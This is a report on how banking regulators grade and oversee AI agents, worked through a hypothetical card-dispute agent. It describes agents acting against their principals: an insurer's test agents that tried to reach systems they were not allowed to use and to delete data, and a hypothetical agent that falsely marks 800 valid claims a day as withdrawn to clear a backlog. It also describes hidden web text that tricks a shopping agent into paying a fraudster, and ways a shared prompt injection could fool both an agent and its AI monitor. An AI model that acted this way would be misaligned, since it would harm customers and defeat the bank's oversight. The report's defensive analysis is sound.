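The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, grades AI slightly differently. It consulted on its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued them on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore closes consultation on guidelines*. The guidelines apply to every financial institution in Singapore and to all forms of AI, including agents.

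Firms should meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of an AI system by 7 October 2028, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). MAS originally proposed giving firms twelve months to meet all of them, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The later date applies to the controls that matter most for an agent, such as human oversight, testing and change management. The guidelines are not law and breaking them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it judges how risky the firm is.

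Under the 2025 proposal, firms would assess the "risk materiality" of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Impact is the harm a failure would do to the firm, its customers and others. Reliance includes how much autonomy the firm gives the system and how far people stay involved, so it is close to what the OCC calls transfer of agency. Firms would then set controls in proportion to the assessed risk.

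The two methods treat complexity differently. Under Singapore's method, the dispute agent scores high on all three measures. The drafting assistant scores low on impact and reliance, but it runs on a large language model, so its high complexity could raise its grade. The script that pays invoices is very simple, which could lower its grade. The OCC's method gives more sensible answers for the assistant and the script, but Singapore's would do better with a highly capable agent that might get around its limits.

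None of the three measures directly concerns what an agent is permitted to do or whether its actions can be reversed. An assessor could consider both under impact, but she could also give the same grade to an agent that refunds the bank's own customers and one that sends money anywhere in the world. MAS seems to recognise that agents need more than the general guidelines. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what extra guidance would be useful, according to Tan. In July it was already working with financial firms to develop safeguards for agents, Lim reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026). These could mean more safety checks before an agent carries out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

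### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation, classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. An annex lists the high-risk uses. Two are specific to finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The annex expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The developer has heavier duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the rules on high-risk systems at banks. The duties were due to apply from 2 August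 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex.

The card-dispute agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, because deciding whether a payment was genuine is closer to fraud detection than to credit scoring. It could refuse thousands of valid claims a day and still face fewer duties under the Act than a credit-scoring model whose recommendations all go to a loan officer. Other EU laws, including those on payments and data protection, would still apply. If the bank began using the agent's notes on customers to decide who gets a loan, that use would be on the Act's high-risk list, even though the agent's powers had not changed.

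The Act's definition of AI mentions autonomy, but autonomy does not determine which uses are on the list. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only through a formal procedure and within limits set by the Act.

| | OCC framework | Singapore guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind banks? | No | No, but MAS considers how well firms follow it | Yes |
| Basis for the grade | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | Impact, complexity and reliance (2025 proposal) | Whether the purpose is on a list |
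| Timing | In use since November 2026 | October 2027 and October 2028 | December 2027 for listed uses |
| Card-dispute agent | High | High | Probably not high-risk |
| Drafting assistant | Low | Low, or somewhat higher because of complexity | Not high-risk |
| Main gap for agents | Risks that build up across many agents | Permissions and reversibility | Power to act |

### What examiners asked in 2026

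US examiners were asking banks about AI well before the OCC published its framework. By early July, AI had become a standing topic in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, an article that relays Reuters reporting based on three people with knowledge of the examinations. Examiners were particularly interested in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They put questions such as these, in writing and in person:

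- What technical limits has the bank placed on the system, and how do people review its work?
- Is there a kill switch, and which people or roles have the power to step in?
- Does the bank have a documented backup plan?
- Do the AI supplier and its subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's own?
- How would the bank disentangle itself from a supplier whose system had been compromised?
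- Does the system use, or draw conclusions from, information it has no permission to use?

The last question is harder to answer than it looks. The hypothetical bank gave its dispute agent no medical records, but the agent reads card payments and can infer a good deal about a customer's health from a series of payments to a cancer clinic. Restricting the agent's access to files would not prevent that inference.

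The agencies were treating these conversations mainly as fact-finding and had not required particular practices. Banks' answers may not have been reassuring, since many banks lacked a kill switch in the October survey that Noto covers. According to Tolomia, JPMorgan Chase was planning to deploy agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention.

By October, three top US regulators were asking banks a wider set of questions about their use of advanced models, Reuters reporters Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes wrote in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). The new questions included whether banks used technology developed in China, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks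 to improve their recovery plans. Each of these claims comes from only two or three unnamed people, so the account may not describe every examination.

The question about Chinese technology covers two situations. A bank that sends customers' data to a service run from China depends on that company and exposes the data to it. If a bank instead downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, it sends no data abroad, but it still has to trust that nobody trained the model to misbehave in certain circumstances. Both concerns would come under provenance, one of the factors in grading a use in the OCC's framework.

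The framework also covers most of the other questions. Kill switches come under resilience, suppliers under assurance, and limits on data under permitted use. The OCC probably wrote down much of what its examiners were already asking, so banks examined in the summer would have found few surprises in November.

### Flexible judgement and predictability

Flexible grading suits a technology that changes this fast. Stanley, who defended the April guidance on similar grounds, argued that a bank cannot fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after deployment and whose uses depend on how inventive its users are. A fixed list would also miss the details that matter most for the dispute agent, such as who reviews the refusals. The OCC intends to update its framework regularly, which is much easier than amending an EU regulation.

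This flexibility leaves banks uncertain about how their agents will be graded. Two examiners could reasonably put the same agent in different tiers, one choosing a higher tier because it can pay refunds and the other a lower tier because the refunds are small. A bank might spend a year building an agent and learn only at its next examination that the OCC expects far more testing. Because the framework sets no standards, a bank that addresses every consideration in it still has no protection. Small banks have fewer lawyers and less contact with their examiners, so they will find it harder to guess what the examiners want.

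The problem is worse because examiners' findings are private. Even if examiners judged payment agents consistently at a hundred banks, the next bank to build one would not know about those judgements. Courts also apply vague standards, but they publish their decisions, so over time people learn what "reasonable care" means in practice.

The OCC has released its internal policy on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Its revised enforcement approach focuses on problems that materially affect a bank's soundness or legal compliance, and allows tougher action against a large or complex bank than against a community bank for the same practice. Banks therefore know more about what happens after an examiner finds a serious weakness, but not much more about how examiners will grade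 an agent's risk.

In May 2026, US banking trade groups recommended keeping the existing guidance on suppliers and training examiners better in how to apply it, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). They did not ask for rigid rules, but they wanted to know how far down the chain of suppliers' suppliers a bank's responsibility goes.

The OCC could make its grading much more predictable without giving up judgement by publishing worked examples. Banks would learn more from a dozen anonymous cases than from another list of factors. Each case would give the agent's permissions, the tier the examiner chose and the facts that would have changed that choice. The OCC could replace the examples as the technology changed, and a bank with an unusual agent could still argue that its case was different.

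## Human oversight and limits on what agents may do

Human oversight can lower an agent's risk grade under the OCC's framework, but the framework sets no standard for how much is enough. The Financial Stability Board gives more specific advice in its sound practices for adopting AI, which it published in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October.

### Twelve voluntary practices

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects firms to adapt them to their size and to what they use AI for, but it strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. The final version has twelve, as listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The first four apply to the whole organisation and the other eight to individual AI systems:

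1. Strategic direction: the board keeps AI use in line with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk.
2. Governance: the firm makes clear who is responsible for AI and its risks.
3. Risk management: it adds AI to its existing risk routines and keeps records of how it uses AI.
4. Adaptability: it updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.
5. Risk assessment: it assesses each use before deployment and afterwards.
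6. Selection: it chooses technology that suits the task and the risk.
7. Data governance: it keeps data accurate, complete and secure.
8. Explainability: it prefers systems it can explain, where appropriate, and adds controls where it can't.
9. Performance: it tests and monitors its systems regularly.
10. Human oversight: people supervise each system in proportion to its risk, complexity and autonomy.
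11. Cybersecurity: it prepares for attacks that involve AI.
12. Suppliers: it manages its dependence on outside AI providers.

The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not write the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, although some of the practices would help with those risks. A bank whose agent runs on a frontier model may therefore need measures beyond these practices.

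Industry groups expect the FSB's text to influence regulators. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers predicted in a joint letter, BPI and IIB (2026), that banking regulators around the world would find the practices instructive. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, asked the FSB to ensure that its examples did not become supervisory expectations. Its letter, GFMA (2026), is addressed to Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chaired the FSB committee responsible for the work. That committee was advising banks on how to control agents two months after the Federal Reserve left them out of its own guidance.

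### Forms of oversight

In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board wrote that oversight is meaningful when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For example, a clerk who can see that a refund is wrong but needs a manager's signature to stop it lacks authority. SR 11-7 set a similar requirement for the people who challenge a bank's models.

The draft lists six common forms of oversight, which a bank can combine.

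| Form | What it involves | At the bank with the card-dispute agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each decision before it takes effect | A clerk approves every refund and refusal | Expensive, and clerks may approve without checking |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person watches and steps in only when needed | A team leader takes over cases the agent is unsure about | Misses mistakes the agent makes confidently |
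| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor the system | A second AI system alerts staff to doubtful refunds | The second system may make the same mistakes |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits | Managers set the $500 cap on refunds | Does not catch individual mistakes |
| Kill switch | People halt the system or cut back what it may do | Staff suspend refunds while the agent goes on drafting letters | Works only after someone has noticed a problem |
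| Contestability | People can appeal against a decision | A customer asks a person to reopen her refused claim | Does nothing for customers who don't appeal |

The FSB suggested human-in-the-loop oversight for decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Its example of human-on-the-loop oversight was a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. It suggested human-in-command oversight for highly autonomous systems, including agents.

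Choosing human-in-command for agents puts most of the human effort before the agent starts work. If nobody reviews most of the agent's decisions, the limits on it have to prevent the worst ones. British firms seem to have made a similar choice. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, agents acting within preset rules were about twice as common as agents that needed approval for certain actions.

### Limits and where they fail

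The final FSB report includes a case study of a large life insurer that tested its AI agents. According to DIGIT, the insurer found that the agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one tried to delete data files. DIGIT gives no success rate, so the test is evidence that such manipulation is possible but not of how often it works.

Most of the controls in the FSB's draft are much stronger when ordinary software enforces them outside the agent. A bank can instruct an agent never to delete files, but the model processes that instruction as text, alongside any text an attacker has planted, which may override it. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete files, any attempt to delete them fails, whatever the agent has read.

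A bank that gives each agent its own identifier, much like an employee's login, can see which agent changed a record and suspend that agent without stopping the others. Without identifiers, a bank like UBS, which has thousands of personal agents, would find it hard to investigate incidents. Identifiers are less useful when an agent uses an employee's login or passes work to a second agent that acts under the first one's name. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials will also appear in the records as that agent.

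Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. The dispute agent needs to see card payments but not payroll or mortgage files. The draft also describes access controls that change permissions in real time. The bank could use them to give the agent access to a customer's records only while it handles her case, so that a malicious instruction hidden in that case could not expose other customers' data.

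Least privilege does not stop an attacker who wants the agent to do something it is already allowed to do. The dispute agent must be able to pay refunds, so a fraudster who tricks it into refunding him needs no extra access. The access an agent will need is also hard to predict, because the agent chooses its own steps. Staff who tire of an agent getting stuck may widen its permissions and never narrow them. The FSB suggested that firms watch for agents querying databases that their tasks don't require, and limit agents' contact with other systems until the firm is confident the agents can use those systems safely.

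A list of prohibited actions covers harms the bank can foresee. It might bar the dispute agent from closing accounts or changing a customer's address. The agent could still cause a forbidden result through permitted steps. For example, it could mark a customer as a suspected fraudster, which leads another system to freeze the customer's accounts automatically. The bank would have to trace both what the agent can do directly and what other software does with its output.

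For payments, the draft suggests requiring approval by a human, or by two parties, above a certain value. This limits the cost of a single mistake, but an agent that needs approval for refunds over $250 could still pay a fraudulent $2,000 claim as eight refunds of $250. The bank also needs running totals for each customer and for the agent as a whole. If the agent normally refunds $1 million a day, an automatic stop at $1.5 million would keep the day's refunds far below the $10 million that a $500 limit per case allows.

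Like the cap on refunds, a limit on payments does not protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses. The bank could instead apply the limit to the size of the claim, so that a person reviews a $2,000 claim whether the agent would approve or refuse it.

The FSB also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that the agent prepares a payment and a person sends it. This would stop a manipulated agent from sending money to a stranger, provided the person checks where the money is going. It would also bring back the staff costs of handling every payment by hand. A cheaper arrangement for the dispute agent would be a simple program that accepts its refund requests and can pay only into the account that made the disputed payment. No text the agent read could then change the destination, although the program could not determine whether a refund was justified.

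Audit trails don't stop an agent's errors as they happen, but staff who review them may catch a problem before it spreads. The FSB recommended recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. With these records, a clerk handling an appeal can see, for example, that the agent never opened the customer's photograph of a receipt. The log of tools is more dependable than the agent's written reasoning because other software can record it. The written reasoning may omit what actually drove the decision, and GFMA said it was unclear whether regulators would accept it as an explanation.

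A kill switch limits how long a failure can last. The draft covers options from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people, which is often more useful. The bank might first stop the dispute agent from paying, then from deciding, and switch it off entirely only if those steps fail. But at 20,000 cases a day, the agent handles about 14 a minute, so if staff take half an hour to notice a fault and agree to act, it will have decided about 420 more cases. Half an hour could be too long for instant payments. The bank can shorten the delay by letting software trigger the switch when refunds pass a set total, and by naming employees who may act without calling a meeting.

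### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final report. It called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It cited feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to The Express Tribune. It also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

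The change on approvals was smaller than it sounds. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the draft had already warned that an agent might stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly. The draft had also proposed human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope people had set. The triggers it mentioned were for switching between forms of oversight, based on performance measures or users' requests. Performance measures show a problem only after decisions have gone wrong, whereas a risk-based trigger can stop the agent before it acts.

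Triggers work best when software can check them without relying on the agent. For the dispute agent, these could include a claim above $250, a refund to a new account, or a third dispute from the same customer in a month. A trigger such as "the case looks unusual" requires judgement. If the agent makes that judgement, an attacker who can mislead it about the case can also mislead it about whether approval is needed. An agent's confidence score has the same weakness, although the FSB's draft gives low confidence as an example of when a person might step in.

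The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final report instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The Express Tribune gives no separate reason for the removal, but the new sentence suggests that the FSB now considers the comparison misleading. GFMA had objected to the comparison in July, arguing that firms should concentrate on accountability, traceability and oversight in proportion to risk, even if some controls resemble those for employees.

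The comparison is more useful for designing controls, such as logins, spending limits and separation of duties, than for predicting behaviour. A new clerk asked to clear the backlog by Friday knows without being told that she should not refund everyone, and she worries about losing her job. An agent may lack both restraints. A year of good work is also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how a clerk will, because the developer can update the underlying model overnight. Dropping the phrase was probably right, as long as banks keep the controls that inspired it.

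More than 120 organisations and individuals responded to the draft, according to the FSB's (2026) list. Most were financial firms, trade groups, consultancies and software companies. None of the largest AI developers is on the list, although much of the advice concerns products they sell.

The responses were mostly favorable. Members of the American Bankers Association (ABA) found the draft "directionally sound". The strongest objections concerned human review. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), another trade group, asked the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* to rename the tenth practice "human accountability and effective oversight". It feared that the word "human" would lead firms to assign people to low-value checking when they could be more useful elsewhere. GFMA also opposed any suggestion that every use needs human oversight, and said firms should judge oversight by whether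 it works in practice rather than by whether a review step exists.

The trade groups' members would pay for the reviewers, so they have a financial interest in needing fewer. The FSB kept the term "human oversight" and asked for more of it in higher-risk uses, but also kept the principle that oversight should be proportionate to risk.

### What it would take to review the dispute agent

If a trained clerk needs three minutes to check one of the dispute agent's decisions, checking all 20,000 each day would take 1,000 hours. That would require 125 clerks working eight-hour shifts without a break. If disputes arrive every day of the year and each clerk works 220 days, the bank would need to employ about 207 clerks.

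A large bank could afford to have clerks review everything its dispute-handling agent does. If a clerk working without the agent needs twelve minutes per dispute, the bank would need 500 clerks per day, so full review would still save three-quarters of the labour. However, the number of reviewers grows in proportion to the number of cases, and a bank with fifty such agents would need more than 10,000 clerks.

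The estimate also depends heavily on the three minutes allowed for each case, which is enough to read the agent's summary but perhaps not the records behind it. The bank would need 417 people a day at ten minutes a case and 21 at thirty seconds. Even at thirty seconds, it could truthfully say that a person had approved every decision. A manager under pressure to cut costs can therefore weaken the control without changing the written policy.

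The bank could instead review only some of the cases.

| What people review | Cases a day | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 20,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Every refusal, if the agent refuses 30% of claims | 6,000 | 300 | 37.5 |
| The 5% of claims above a value limit | 1,000 | 50 | 6.25 |
| A random sample of 2% | 400 | 20 | 2.5 |

Reviewing only the claims above a value limit cuts the work by 95%. It also protects much of the bank's money, because mistakes on the largest claims cost the most. But if the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and mistakes are no more common in large claims, reviewers will see only 10 of the 200 wrong decisions each day. The other 190 will mostly affect customers with small claims, and a wrongly refused $80 can matter a great deal to someone with little money.

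A random sample catches even fewer mistakes but can show whether the agent's error rate is rising. The 400 sampled cases should normally contain about four wrong decisions. If an update tripled the error rate, they would contain about twelve, and the bank could investigate the next day. The bank would still need a way to find the customers the agent had already treated wrongly.

The most sensible arrangement for the dispute agent is probably for people to review every refusal, every claim above the value limit and a 2% sample of the rest. This would take about 350 hours a day, or 44 shifts, which is roughly a third of the work of full review. No claim would be refused without a person having looked at it.

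### Why reviewers approve too much

All of these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers notice mistakes when they see them. That assumption is doubtful, because reviewers can rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion (automation bias) or approve one case after another without really checking them (rubber-stamping). The FSB's June draft warns against both, but its section on human oversight gives no measurements of how common they are.

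Experiments in other fields suggest the problem is serious. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A clerk who sees the agent's decision before forming her own view is in a similar position, usually with much less training.

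Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk who reviews 160 of its dispute decisions in a shift will see one or two mistakes a day. If clerks also missed 30%, a team of 125 would miss about 60 of the 200 wrong decisions it reviewed each day. Reading a case file is different from searching a picture, so the clerks' actual miss rate could be much lower or higher.

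This evidence partly supports the trade groups. The IIF argued that AI systems might prove better than people at watching for rare events, and human attention does seem to suffer during that kind of monitoring. Requiring a person to look at everything could create a lot of work without improving safety much.

The FSB's draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, tracking how often they overrule the system, and investigating reviewers who approve everything. It also recommends that people who did not help build the system monitor it after deployment. These measures should help, but approval rates are a weak signal. When an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its decisions and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Over 20 shifts, the perfect reviewer would overrule the agent about 32 times and the other never would, so the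 bank could tell them apart within a month, but identifying a reviewer who catches half the mistakes would take much longer.

The bank would learn more by planting cases with known errors. If it adds five to each clerk's shift, it will know within a few weeks what share she catches, and errors will also become less rare. It could also hide the agent's decision on a small sample of cases and ask clerks to decide for themselves. At twelve minutes a case, 100 of these blind reviews a day would take 20 hours, and they would show what clerks decide without the agent's influence. An examiner who wants to know whether oversight works should probably ask for these results before asking how many reviewers the bank employs.

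### Letting AI do part of the monitoring

The FSB's June draft responds to the problem of scale by suggesting that AI could do some of the monitoring. It says that AI-in-the-loop may become warranted as firms use more AI, and that some monitoring may have to be continuous or automated. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treats this as the draft's main message on oversight, which is a fair reading for agents that work faster than people can follow.

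The IIF reports that 81% of the financial firms in its 2026 survey used AI to automate or support the governance of AI models. That category is broad enough to include software that helps write documentation, so the share using AI to monitor other AI systems in operation may be lower. GFMA argued that approving agents before deployment is not enough, because what they can do may change afterwards, and asked the FSB to cover monitoring while they run.

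Suppose the bank has a second AI system check all 20,000 of the dispute agent's decisions. It catches 80% of the 200 wrong ones and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones. Clerks would then receive 556 cases a day, including 160 real mistakes, and reviewing them would take about 28 hours of work. The bank would need three or four people instead of the 125 needed to check everything. Nearly three in ten of their cases would contain a mistake, instead of one in a hundred, which should make the mistakes easier to notice. The second system would miss 40 wrong decisions, fewer than the 60 that tired clerks might miss.

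The 80% is the least certain part of this calculation because it depends on the agent and the monitor making different mistakes. If both run on the same model and the agent misreads foreign merchants' names, the monitor may misread them too and pass every case. An attacker's hidden instruction could also mislead both, since they read the same documents. The bank can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using a model from a different developer for the monitor, or by giving the monitor only the payment records and not the text written by strangers. Simple rules, such as a daily limit on refunds, also help because they apply regardless of what a document says. People also need to review a random sample of the cases the monitor passed to find out what it misses.

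Human oversight becomes harder the longer an agent works alone. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned for agents to run for several hours in 2026, and that its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has said agents that run longer are not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. An agent that works for a day may take thousands of steps, and a person who sees only the finished result cannot meaningfully approve them. For such agents, the bank would have to rely on triggers that interrupt the work and monitors that follow each step.

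The FSB's draft leaves ultimate accountability with the financial institution and individual people, even when machines do most of the monitoring. An employee could therefore be held accountable for a refund that no person saw.

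## Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake

When a bank's AI agent makes a mistake, the bank has to answer to its supervisor, and in Britain a named executive may have to answer too. Whether the customer gets her money back depends on payment law. If the bank pays her, it may try to recover the money from the AI model's developer, but whether it can depends mostly on their contract, and software suppliers usually cap what they will pay. So a bank may owe a customer $400 for a claim its agent wrongly refused, even if its managers did nothing wrong and its supplier owes it nothing.

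### A manager's "reasonable steps"

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 because few executives had faced penalties for the failures behind the 2008 crisis. A bank must assign each important area of its business to a senior manager, whom the regulators must approve, and set out her responsibilities in a formal statement. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her, but only if they prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent it.

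Suppose the hypothetical bank with the card-dispute agent is British, and tells the agent to clear a backlog. The agent finds that the quickest way to close a case is to mark the claim as withdrawn, and does this to 800 customers a day who never withdrew their claims. The bank has failed to refund customers who were legally entitled to refunds. The head of operations, the senior manager responsible, never imagined the agent would do this.

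Her surprise is only a partial defence, because even if she could not have predicted this shortcut, she should have known that agents take shortcuts. The FSB's final report makes the same point. Galletti (2026) warned bankers in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that such actions can be hard to spot in real time.

This mistake would have been easy to spot. If customers normally withdraw 1% of claims, withdrawals would have jumped from 200 a day to 1,000, and a simple alert would have shown this on the first day. A manager would have a strong defence if they had set up such an alert, had independent staff test the agent, and stopped it that afternoon. Their defence would be weak if they had approved the agent on its developer's assurances and learned of the problem from complaints three weeks later, when the agent would already have closed 16,800 valid claims.

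The PRA has already penalised a bank executive for relying on a supplier's word. In 2023 it fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new IT system in 2018. He had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking thoroughly enough. That supplier belonged to the same group as TSB, so he could question it more easily than most banks can question an AI developer.

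US supervisors can also fine or ban individual bankers, but US banks do not have to assign each area to a named executive in advance. After a failure, investigators may first have to establish who was in charge of the agent.

### The outcome of the Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The resulting report, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), appeared on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

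The FCA's review left the Senior Managers Regime as it is. No firm had argued for changing its model of accountability, and the reviewers agreed that it still applies when AI does the work. A bank cannot shift the blame onto its agent because, as the reviewers also noted, AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be sued or prosecuted.

The review is less reassuring about how the regime will work in practice. It describes five human roles, according to how much the AI does:

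| Human role | What the AI does | How well the Senior Managers Regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Well |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | Well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Well, if people challenge its output |
| Approver | Prepares actions for a person to authorise | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while a person monitors | Managers will struggle to show that they had meaningful control |

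The senior manager responsible for the dispute agent, in the last row, is still clearly accountable, but she may struggle to show that she had any real control over a decision the agent made in seconds. Firms told the FCA that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make them more confident about using autonomous AI. The review recommended that the FCA monitor the shift towards these systems and clarify how its existing rules apply to them.

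The review's seven recommendations are advice to the FCA's board, which decides what to do with them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman told clients to expect clarification of the regime and, later in the year, a publication on good and poor practice. Worked examples like the withdrawn claims would help managers most, because they would show how much testing and monitoring the FCA considers enough.

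The reviewers also wanted the FCA to study the boundary between companies it regulates and those it does not. They recommended doing this within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. The regime covers the bank's executives but usually not those of a company whose general-purpose chatbot helps people manage their money. About 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and few of them realise that the usual routes to compensation will not apply. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that supervisors can no longer look only at one firm at a time.

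### When a payment counts as authorised

If the bank's own agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has the same rights as if a clerk had refused it. It is harder to say who should bear the loss when the customer uses her own agent, such as a shopping assistant that logs in to her account and pays for things. This usually depends on whether the payment was authorised.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much a customer can lose to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else makes it without the customer's actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. However, if she gave that person her card or password, his transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that person is no longer authorised. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this rule even when he exceeds her instructions, so if she lends her nephew her debit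 card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she bears the loss.

The act refers to a "person", which an AI agent is not. A bank could argue that the customer authorised the transfer, either because the agent is her tool and she therefore made the transfer herself, or because she gave her password to the company that runs the agent. In the finance newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) describes Regulation E as shifting liability to customers who share their passwords. That is roughly right when the agent itself misbehaves, but too broad when a thief steals the password from the agent's developer, because the customer never gave the thief access.

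Under British and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank has to prove that she consented, and a record that somebody used her password is not necessarily enough. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, less up to £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. She can lose this protection if she is grossly negligent with her password, and a bank might well argue that giving it to an unlicensed agent was grossly negligent.

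Banks in Britain and the EU must also check many online payments with a second factor, such as approval in the bank's app. An agent that has only the password often can't complete this check, so the customer sees the payment before it goes through. This protects the customer but prevents the agent from working alone. The FCA's reviewers concluded that the payment rules are designed for a human approver and are not ready for a customer who gives permission today for a payment her agent makes next week.

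Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent access to her bank account and asks it to buy running shoes for no more than $120.

| What happens | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys hiking boots for $110 from an honest shop | Authorised; she depends on the shop's returns policy | Probably authorised, but she can return most online purchases within 14 days |
| Hidden text on a fake shop's website tricks the agent into sending $900 to a fraudster | Probably authorised, so the bank owes her nothing | Unclear; she can argue that she never consented to this payment |
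| A thief steals her password from the agent's developer and sends himself $900 | Probably unauthorised; she loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it | Unauthorised; she loses at most £35 or €50 unless she was grossly negligent |

The boots are mainly a matter for consumer law, since the bank paid the right shop the right amount. The tricked agent is the hardest case. A British customer might have another way to get her money back, because since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters deceive into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. But those rules apply when a fraudster deceives the customer. Her bank could argue that the payment was authorised because the agent had her permission, and that the fraudster deceived only the agent. Regulators could close this gap by treating deception of a customer's agent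 as deception of the customer.

The bank may also struggle to tell the last two cases apart, because in both its records show a correct password and a $900 payment to a stranger. The evidence of what went wrong is in the agent developer's logs, which the developer may have no duty to share with the bank.

### Why banks restricted customers' agents

Several of the largest US banks decided in autumn 2026 to keep most outside agents out of customers' accounts. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in just any external agent because unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026).

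*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based mostly on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of the banks' reasons for limiting outside agents. Banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, generally because the customers had shared their passwords. Most banks forbid this and require people to log in themselves. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

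The banks' main difficulty was that they often could not tell what they were dealing with. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account by itself. This weakens the evidence for the more alarming claims, because if a bank can't see the customer's instructions, an agent that appears to act independently may be doing exactly what the customer asked. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

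Even so, the banks had good reason to be cautious, because an agent with a customer's full login can usually do almost anything she can do online. In the example, the $120 limit existed only in her instructions to the agent, so the bank could not enforce it.

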